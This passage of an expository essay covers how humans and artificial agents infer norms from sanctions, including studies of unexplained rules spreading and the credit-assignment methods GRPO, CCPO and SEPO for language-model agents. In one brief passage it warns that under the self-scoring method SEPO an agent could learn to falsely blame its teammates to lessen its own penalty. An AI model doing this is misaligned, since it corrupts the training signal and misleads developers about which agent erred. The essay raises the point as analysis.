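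A second study linked this change to the missing reason. People who received a directive without a reason rated eating purple berries as more strongly forbidden, by 1.25 points on the same scale, than people who received a directive with one. People in later generations also came to believe that the berries were unsafe, although the first generation had read only that Glerks found them "icky".

When a rule is passed on without its reason, it can also spread to agents it was never meant for. In a third study, the berries were unsafe for Hibbles, but participants wrote as Glerk parents talking to their own children. By the fourth generation, 44% told the children not to eat the berries and gave no reason, while only 3% told them not to feed the berries to Hibbles and gave no reason. A forager in the Glerks' position would give up a safe food because of a rule meant to protect Hibbles.

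In the fourth study, the chain began with a rule that Glerks were not allowed to eat purple berries, given without a reason. Most people passed the rule on, but over the generations more of them added a reason, usually that the berries were dangerous. A learner that receives such an explanation cannot tell from the words alone whether the reason came with the original rule or someone earlier in the chain guessed it.

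Nobody in these studies received a sanction, and all the participants were adults in the United States who heard from one person once. Advice might not become a prohibition if there were repeated contact or if the people passing on the rule disagreed. The results still matter for sanctions, because an offender whose only explanation is a directive may infer a broader or stricter norm than the group holds.

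### Artificial agents that explain their sanctions

Teaching a machine by reward and punishment involves the same ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes work by Thomaz and Breazeal, who noticed that people training an agent used negative feedback to mean either that the last action was bad or that the agent should now correct the situation. A virtual agent learned to bake a cake in fewer trials and with fewer failures when they had it respond to negative feedback by undoing its last action where it could. In a separate experiment, a robot learning to press buttons waited after negative feedback for the teacher to guide it with speech and gestures.

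*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) compares sanctions with two milder reactions in a simulated pandemic. A *tell* is a message stating what the agent did and what penalty may follow. A *hint*, such as coldness towards someone with symptoms, shows disapproval without a stated reason. One hundred agents, 30 of them infected at the start, moved between their homes, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm was that infected agents should stay out of public places, and the sanction for breaking it was compulsory quarantine at home. The agents used Q-learning and could also learn from reactions they witnessed.

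Tzeng and colleagues tried to give each group the same amount of information. In the group with sanctions alone, sanctions followed in 38% of cases. In the other groups with social reactions, sanctions followed in 20% of cases and a milder reaction in another 18%. The table shows each group after it had settled.

| Reactions available | Healthy agents | Dead agents | Infected agents who stayed home |
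|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% | 61% |
| Sanctions | 78% | 20% | 96% |
| Sanctions and messages | 76% | 21% | 95% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67% | 29% | 95% |
| Sanctions and hints | 98% | 2% | 99% |

Replacing almost half of the sanctions with messages made very little difference, which suggests that a message can have much of the effect of a sanction without confining anyone. Hints appear to have worked far better than explicit messages, but the two weren't tested on equal terms. A message counted as a warning with 50% of the weight of a sanction. A hint counted for only 30%, but agents in the hint group also received immediate emotional rewards and penalties weighted at a further 50%. These agents also learned to get vaccinated, although no norm required it. Their vaccination rate was 94%, compared with 35% in the message group, which may account for much of their better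 health.

The experiment also leaves attribution largely untested. Every message was honest, and the researchers had already converted each message and hint into a number, so the agents did not have to work out what it meant. In *Punish and Voice*, an earlier study that Tzeng and colleagues discuss, punishment combined with a statement of the norm produced higher and more stable cooperation, both among people and in a simulation. In *Noe* (2021), simulated agents waiting in queues established a norm faster when they took account of emotions and likely consequences than when they relied on sanctions alone. The study added emotions and consequences together, so it does not show how much the emotions contributed.

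Offenders can also give explanations. Tzeng and colleagues describe two studies in which agents that departed from a norm gave their reasons or revealed their circumstances, and the resulting norms were more robust. An observer that hears the reason can learn that the norm has an exception, instead of concluding that the group does not enforce the norm.

### False and self-serving explanations

An honest sanctioner can give a false explanation if, for example, it mistakes blue juice for purple and accuses the forager of eating a purple berry. This does less harm than an unexplained sanction would, because the forager knows what it ate and can reject the accusation instead of searching its recent behaviour for a rule it might have broken. It may also learn something true, since the accusation suggests that the group objects to eating purple berries.

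A dishonest explanation is more dangerous. A rival that wants the purple berries for itself can announce that they are taboo, and a forager that believes every explanation will avoid them from then on. This takes only one lie, whereas corrupting a long record of sanctions takes hundreds of false entries. A sanctioner may also lie about its motives. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* treats punishers as anticipating how observers will judge them, so a punisher may choose a punishment partly to look fair.

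People who see someone punished draw conclusions about the act and the authority together. In *What people learn from punishment*, participants watched authorities punish people in imaginary societies. MIT's *Learning from punishment*, an account of this research, reports that participants judged how wrong the act was and whether the authority was just, selfish or biased. How much a punishment changed these judgments depended on what participants already believed about the act and the authority.

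Suppose such a learner thinks there is a 10% chance that purple berries are taboo and a 20% chance that its neighbour is a selfish rival. An honest neighbour responds to purple berries with an accusation 30% of the time if they are taboo and 1% of the time if they are not. A rival does so 30% of the time in either case. One accusation raises the probability of a taboo to 33%, but it also raises the probability of a rival to 66%. If the learner had started with only a 2% chance of a rival, the same accusation would have raised the probability of a taboo to 68%. A stranger's explanation is therefore weak evidence until the learner has some other reason to trust the stranger.

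The learner can also check the stated cause against experience, which is much easier than finding the cause unaided because there is one hypothesis to test instead of 24. If the forager is 90% sure that purple berries are taboo, and the group would punish 30% of violations, then its confidence falls below 50% after it sees others eat seven purple berries without a sanction. If the group would punish only 10% of violations, it has to see 21 eaten. Experience is a poor check on explanations when enforcement is rare, which is also when people in the pirate experiments made the least use of a true explanation.

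An agent can test the reason given for a sanction in the same way. The agents that Köster and colleagues trained never traced their poisoning to the pink berries. An agent that already knew the cause and the delay could have confirmed both by checking whether its berries lost value at the predicted step.

An explanation that is true but too narrow is harder to detect. If the neighbour names only the purple berry when the group also forbids red ones, everything the forager sees will fit what it was told until the forager or someone else is punished for eating a red berry.

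A false taboo can escape these checks if everyone believes it. Nobody will then eat purple berries in view of the others, so the forager never sees anyone eat one and go unpunished. Its only remaining test is to eat one itself. If others have come to enforce the taboo by then, they will punish the forager, and the explanation, though it began as a lie, will now correctly describe the norm.

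## Sanctions on agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model can read an accusation, which the reinforcement learners in the earlier experiments could not do. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software around it carries out the actions specified in the text. A sanction can change such an agent in two ways. The agent can read the sanction and perhaps save a note about it, or a developer can turn the sanction into a reward and use it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it generates.

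Suppose an agent arranges appointments for a repair firm. In one week it sends 40 messages to customers through a messaging service. The following Monday, the service forwards a customer's complaint about inappropriate messages and suspends the agent's account. The customer was objecting to message 12, a reminder that arrived late on Tuesday evening. The other 39 messages were acceptable.

Leibo and colleagues make a similar division in their theory of human norms. They associate explicit norms, which people can put into words, with adaptation to the current context. They associate implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, with long-term memory. By analogy, a note could hold a rule such as "no reminders after nine", while training might be better at teaching the agent how many reminders are too many.

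### A sanction that the agent reads

On the first route, the attribution is text. The model receives the complaint and some record of the week, and generates an explanation, for example that the customer disliked the late reminder. If the agent saves this explanation, the agent can read it before writing later messages. A developer can read it too, and correct or delete it.

An agent can fail to identify the punished action because its record is incomplete. A model whose weights stay fixed can use only what it learned in training and what is in its *context*, the text it receives before generating a response. In NormGym, Li and colleagues gave the newcomer only its list of violations and the last ten steps, which was enough because the sanctions were immediate. If the repair firm's agent keeps only its last ten messages, message 12 is no longer in its context when the complaint arrives, and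 the agent can attribute the complaint only to messages 31 to 40. With a full record, it would have to consider all forty messages, or only two if the complaint named a customer who had received two of them.

The agent may also choose a familiar explanation over the right one. It might decide that it had sent too many messages, a common complaint about automated senders, and send only twenty the next week, some of them still late at night. If the suspension came without a complaint, the agent might mistake it for a technical fault, as a forager might mistake a sanction for a robbery, and open a new account.

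A wrong explanation can do lasting harm because the agent rereads it before each decision. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such notes on an investment task that used recorded share prices. The model's weights stayed fixed, but at intervals it wrote a diagnosis of its recent results and read it before later decisions. The diagnoses raised the average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.68 to 2.13. When the researchers replaced each diagnosis with one from another period, the ratio was 1.54. This suggests that the diagnoses helped because they fitted the events, although results varied widely between runs. The task also involved market losses rather than sanctions.

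The diagnoses were less reliable when conditions had just changed. In one run, they agreed with a fixed rule about the state of the market in 40 of 49 periods, but in only 5 of the 9 periods around a change. An agent might have similar trouble interpreting a sanction soon after a group changes its norms.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Most experiments on sanctions among these agents measure cooperation. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether agents built on GPT-4o behaved like people in two games. In the first game, an agent watched a player keep all of the $10 they could have shared. The agent could pay $2 to reduce the player's winnings by $6. A second agent then learned whether the first agent had punished the player, and decided how much money to entrust to the first agent.

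People trust those who punish selfishness more than those who don't. At first, the agents sent similar amounts to punishers and non-punishers. They sent punishers 22% more after the researchers added a prompt that asked what kind of person their partner was. A sanction in the context therefore changed the agents' behaviour only once they had a reason to interpret it. They did not have to work out which act was punished, because the punished player had done only one thing.

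Cross and colleagues also found that agents punished less often when nobody would know, though many still did. In the second game, groups of four paid into a common fund. Letting agents gossip about one another to future partners increased cooperation. Letting them also exclude a player produced a further increase like the one seen in people, but only after the researchers added a prompt about maximising long-term earnings.

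Punishment can affect these agents differently from people. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the chance to punish raises people's final contributions to a common fund by about 12 units of play money. It lowered language-model agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 units, depending on model size. The agents also showed almost no tendency to punish more after being punished. A learner among such agents would have less reason to suspect retaliation, but its own sanctions might have little effect on them.

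The size of the penalty can matter. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over the population by the second iteration when the model chose the severity of punishments. All the agents moved to cooperative strategies when the researchers set higher penalties. In other studies, agents have a say in the institution. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), they choose each round between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), they elect managers under rules that can make punishment more or less transparent.

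These comparisons vary who can see a punishment, how large it is and which institution imposes it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* also presented the same sanction under four labels. None of these comparisons varies the delay before a sanction, tests the effect of naming the punished act, or compares the same sanction from different sources to see what a newcomer concludes about the norm.

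*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) predicts that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by watching its sanctions, even those directed at others. NormGym tests this prediction more closely than the cooperation games do, but supports it only weakly. The models learned mainly from their own violations, and their beliefs hardly improved after they saw others comply. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 of the 200 steps, although they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned after that.

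The models did more than copy the majority, though. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never treated the habit as the norm.

### A sanction that changes the weights

On the second route, a credit rule does the attribution. The developer gives the week a reward, perhaps −1 for the complaint and suspension, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights:

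change in weights ∝ Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is a token, sₜ is the text before it, and Aₜ is the token's credit. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π makes the token more likely. A negative credit reverses the direction, which makes the token less likely. The rule produces no description of what the penalty was for, so the developer has to test the agent afterwards to find out what it learned.

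If every token receives an equal share of the penalty and the forty messages are equally long, message 12 receives 2.5% of the penalty and the 39 harmless messages receive the other 97.5%. Zhang gives a similar example, in which one wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

Comparing several attempts at the same task can correct this. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures each attempt's reward against the average for its group:

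Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the developer could run the same week four times, and the agent sent a late reminder in only one of the runs. The rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, so every token in the first run receives a credit of −1.73 and every token in the others receives 0.58. The credits for a greeting that appears in all four runs cancel out, but the late reminder appears only in the first, so nothing offsets its −1.73. Comparing the runs identifies the late reminder as the forbidden act, but this requires three more runs of the same week.

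Zhang's survey covers 69 papers and describes methods that assign credit to tokens, turns or agents. A turn is one complete response by the model, followed by the environment's reaction. Token-level credit matters most when a model writes a single long answer, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, which may run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. When an agent acts over many turns, a credit rule has to identify both the turn that mattered and the tokens that mattered within it. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

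In the repair firm's case, turn-level credit would trace the sanction to message 12. Token-level credit might then trace it to the choice of a late hour rather than the polite greeting. If one agent chose the time and another wrote the text, the developer would also need to assign credit to each agent. Of the 56 main methods in the survey, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents that act over many turns or for mixed settings, and only four are for teams.

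Zhang defines the causal credit of a token, message or other unit as a difference between two average rewards, with everything else starting from the same state:

credit = E[R | the actual act] − E[R | a reference act]

The credit assigned to message 12 depends on what the developer compares it with. If the developer compares it with sending nothing, the credit includes the benefit of reminding the customer about the appointment. If the developer compares it with the same reminder sent at noon, the credit reflects only the effect of the late hour. A penalty for sending the reminder at all would teach the agent a broader rule than the customer intended.

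Li and colleagues also tried to train attribution directly. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the NormGym norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four kinds of exercise, such as picking the right norm from a list or judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. Training the model both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves worked best, raising its success rate from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes). The model's beliefs still hardly changed when it saw what happened to other agents, so it had not learned to make better use of the sanctions they received.

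### Which agent in the team

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to assign credit within a team of language models. In its experiments, one model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and another, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. A program called a verifier checks the answer. If both models receive the same reward, a useless Thinker gets credit whenever the Solver is right.

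Their method, CCPO, instead compares the team's reward with what it would have received without agent i:

Δᵢ = R(whole team) − R(team without agent i)

This is a difference reward whose default is that the agent contributes nothing. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the team is right and the Solver alone would have been wrong. It gets 0 when its reasoning made no difference and −1 when it misled the Solver. The method rescales these values before training. Without the Solver there is no answer to check, so the Solver receives a mix of the team's score and the score it gets working alone.

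Li, Tian and colleagues trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. With GRPO as the training algorithm, CCPO beat the shared reward on the main test, MATH500, for all four language models they tried. The gains were 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 more correct answers out of 500. Across all the tests in this comparison, CCPO did better in 13 cases and worse in 5. With a different training algorithm, one model scored lower on MATH500 with CCPO (84.4%) than with the shared reward (87.0%). Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation, so small gains are weak evidence that the credit rule caused them.

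Suppose the repair firm uses two agents, a planner that chooses when to send messages and a writer that composes them. The team receives −1 for the complaint. If the writer working alone would have sent the reminder at noon, and the customer would not have complained, the planner's credit is −1. If the writer would also have sent it late and the customer would still have complained, the planner's credit is 0. The developer can run the writer alone, but cannot find out how the real customer would have reacted. The developer could use a simulated customer, but it would have to object to late reminders, so whoever built it would already need to know the norm.

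The same researchers tested a second method, SEPO, that avoids this problem by having the agents score themselves and each other. The scores adjust the shared reward only slightly. With the default settings, if the scores gave the planner 70% of the responsibility for a failure and its usual share was 50%, the planner would receive −1.04 instead of −1. Li, Tian and colleagues warn that such scores can be noisy or exploitable. An agent that loses less when others take the blame could learn to accuse the others.

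### When equal credit does better

Finer credit is useful only if it is accurate. In the investment task, Xu and colleagues divided the software around the language model into a planner, a set of tools and a memory. They compared three ways to assign credit for an investment result. Uniform credit treated all three parts alike. A combined scheme used each part's record, what would have happened with a default part in its place, and its average contribution across all eight combinations of parts. The third scheme used a language model.

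Uniform credit produced the highest Sharpe ratio. However, the paper also describes faults in the credit software and gives conflicting figures for the finer schemes:

| Credit rule | Main results | Before the faults were fixed | After the fixes, according to an appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 | 1.96 | 2.13 |
| Language model assigns credit | 1.49 | 1.87 | −0.53 |
| Combined scheme | 1.04 | 1.51 | −0.07 |

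Xu and colleagues state that the main results also come from the corrected software, so the correction does not explain why they differ so much from the last column. Uniform credit comes first in every column, but the size of its advantage is unreliable. The final test also had only 28 episodes. Because the model's weights stayed fixed, the credit affected only the software's choices, such as how to use stored memories. The result is therefore a warning about noisy credit in general but does not show that uniform credit is best for training a language model.

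Finer credit could do harm. Suppose a language model reads each complaint against the repair firm and puts all the blame on one message. It is right 30% of the time, and otherwise blames the longest message of the week. Long messages then receive 70% of the blame, and the agent learns to write short ones. Under uniform credit, each message receives only 2.5% of the blame. Learning is slow, but the agent can still discover by comparing weeks that complaints follow late reminders. More complaints would not correct the finer rule's errors, because it always errs by blaming the longest message.

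### Where a sanction differs from a task reward

The methods in Zhang's survey, CCPO and the investment system were all built for task rewards, such as a reward for a correct answer or a profitable trade. Three assumptions that are reasonable for such tasks can be false for sanctions.

Training a language model on whole episodes assumes that the developer knows when each episode ends. This is true of a mathematics problem, because a verifier can check the answer as soon as the model gives it. But suppose an agent sends appointment reminders for a firm, and the developer treats each week, ending on Sunday, as one episode. The agent sends a reminder late, and the customer complains on Monday. If the developer has already rewarded the week for its completed appointments, training has made the late reminder more likely. If the complaint then counts against the new week, it penalises the next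 forty messages, which did not cause it. The developer could wait a month before training on each week, but this would slow down all learning, and some complaints would still arrive too late.

A task reward also usually comes from a single verifier that applies the same test every time, whereas customers have different standards. One who works nights may welcome a reminder at 11 p.m. Complaints can also be false, as when a competitor complains about a message that bothered nobody. If training treats a single complaint as proof that the agent did wrong, the agent can learn to treat every customer according to one person's preference or lie. CCPO does not address this problem because its comparison assumes the verifier's judgment is correct.

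The hardest assumption to replace is that the developer can replay what happened. Zhang distinguishes between feeding a model the same text again, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment. To estimate the effect of message 12 fairly, the developer would have to restore everything that affects the outcome, including the customer, who has already read the message. Of 42 methods Zhang examined in detail, 19 explicitly deal with limits on replay.

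Without replay, the developer has only the log, and Zhang proves that a log of texts, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose half of the firm's customers have asked for reminders, and the agent sends reminders to exactly those customers. The log does not record who asked, and nobody complains. In one possible world, the customers who asked would have complained if they had received nothing, while the others would not have minded a reminder. In another, the customers who asked would not have minded receiving nothing, but the others would have complained about a reminder. Sending a reminder to a random customer, rather than sending nothing, lowers the chance of a complaint from one half to zero in the first world and raises it from zero to one half in the second. Both worlds produce the same log, so the developer cannot tell from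 it which credit is right, however much data it contains.

An explanation can supply some of the information that replay would have provided. If the complaint identifies message 12 and objects to the hour it was sent, the developer can penalize only that message, whenever the complaint arrives. The agent reads the explanation on the first route, and the developer uses it to direct training on the second. If the explanation is false, this training puts the mistake into the weights. A developer can delete a mistaken note from one agent's memory, but a mistake in the weights affects every agent that runs on the same model and may require further training to correct.
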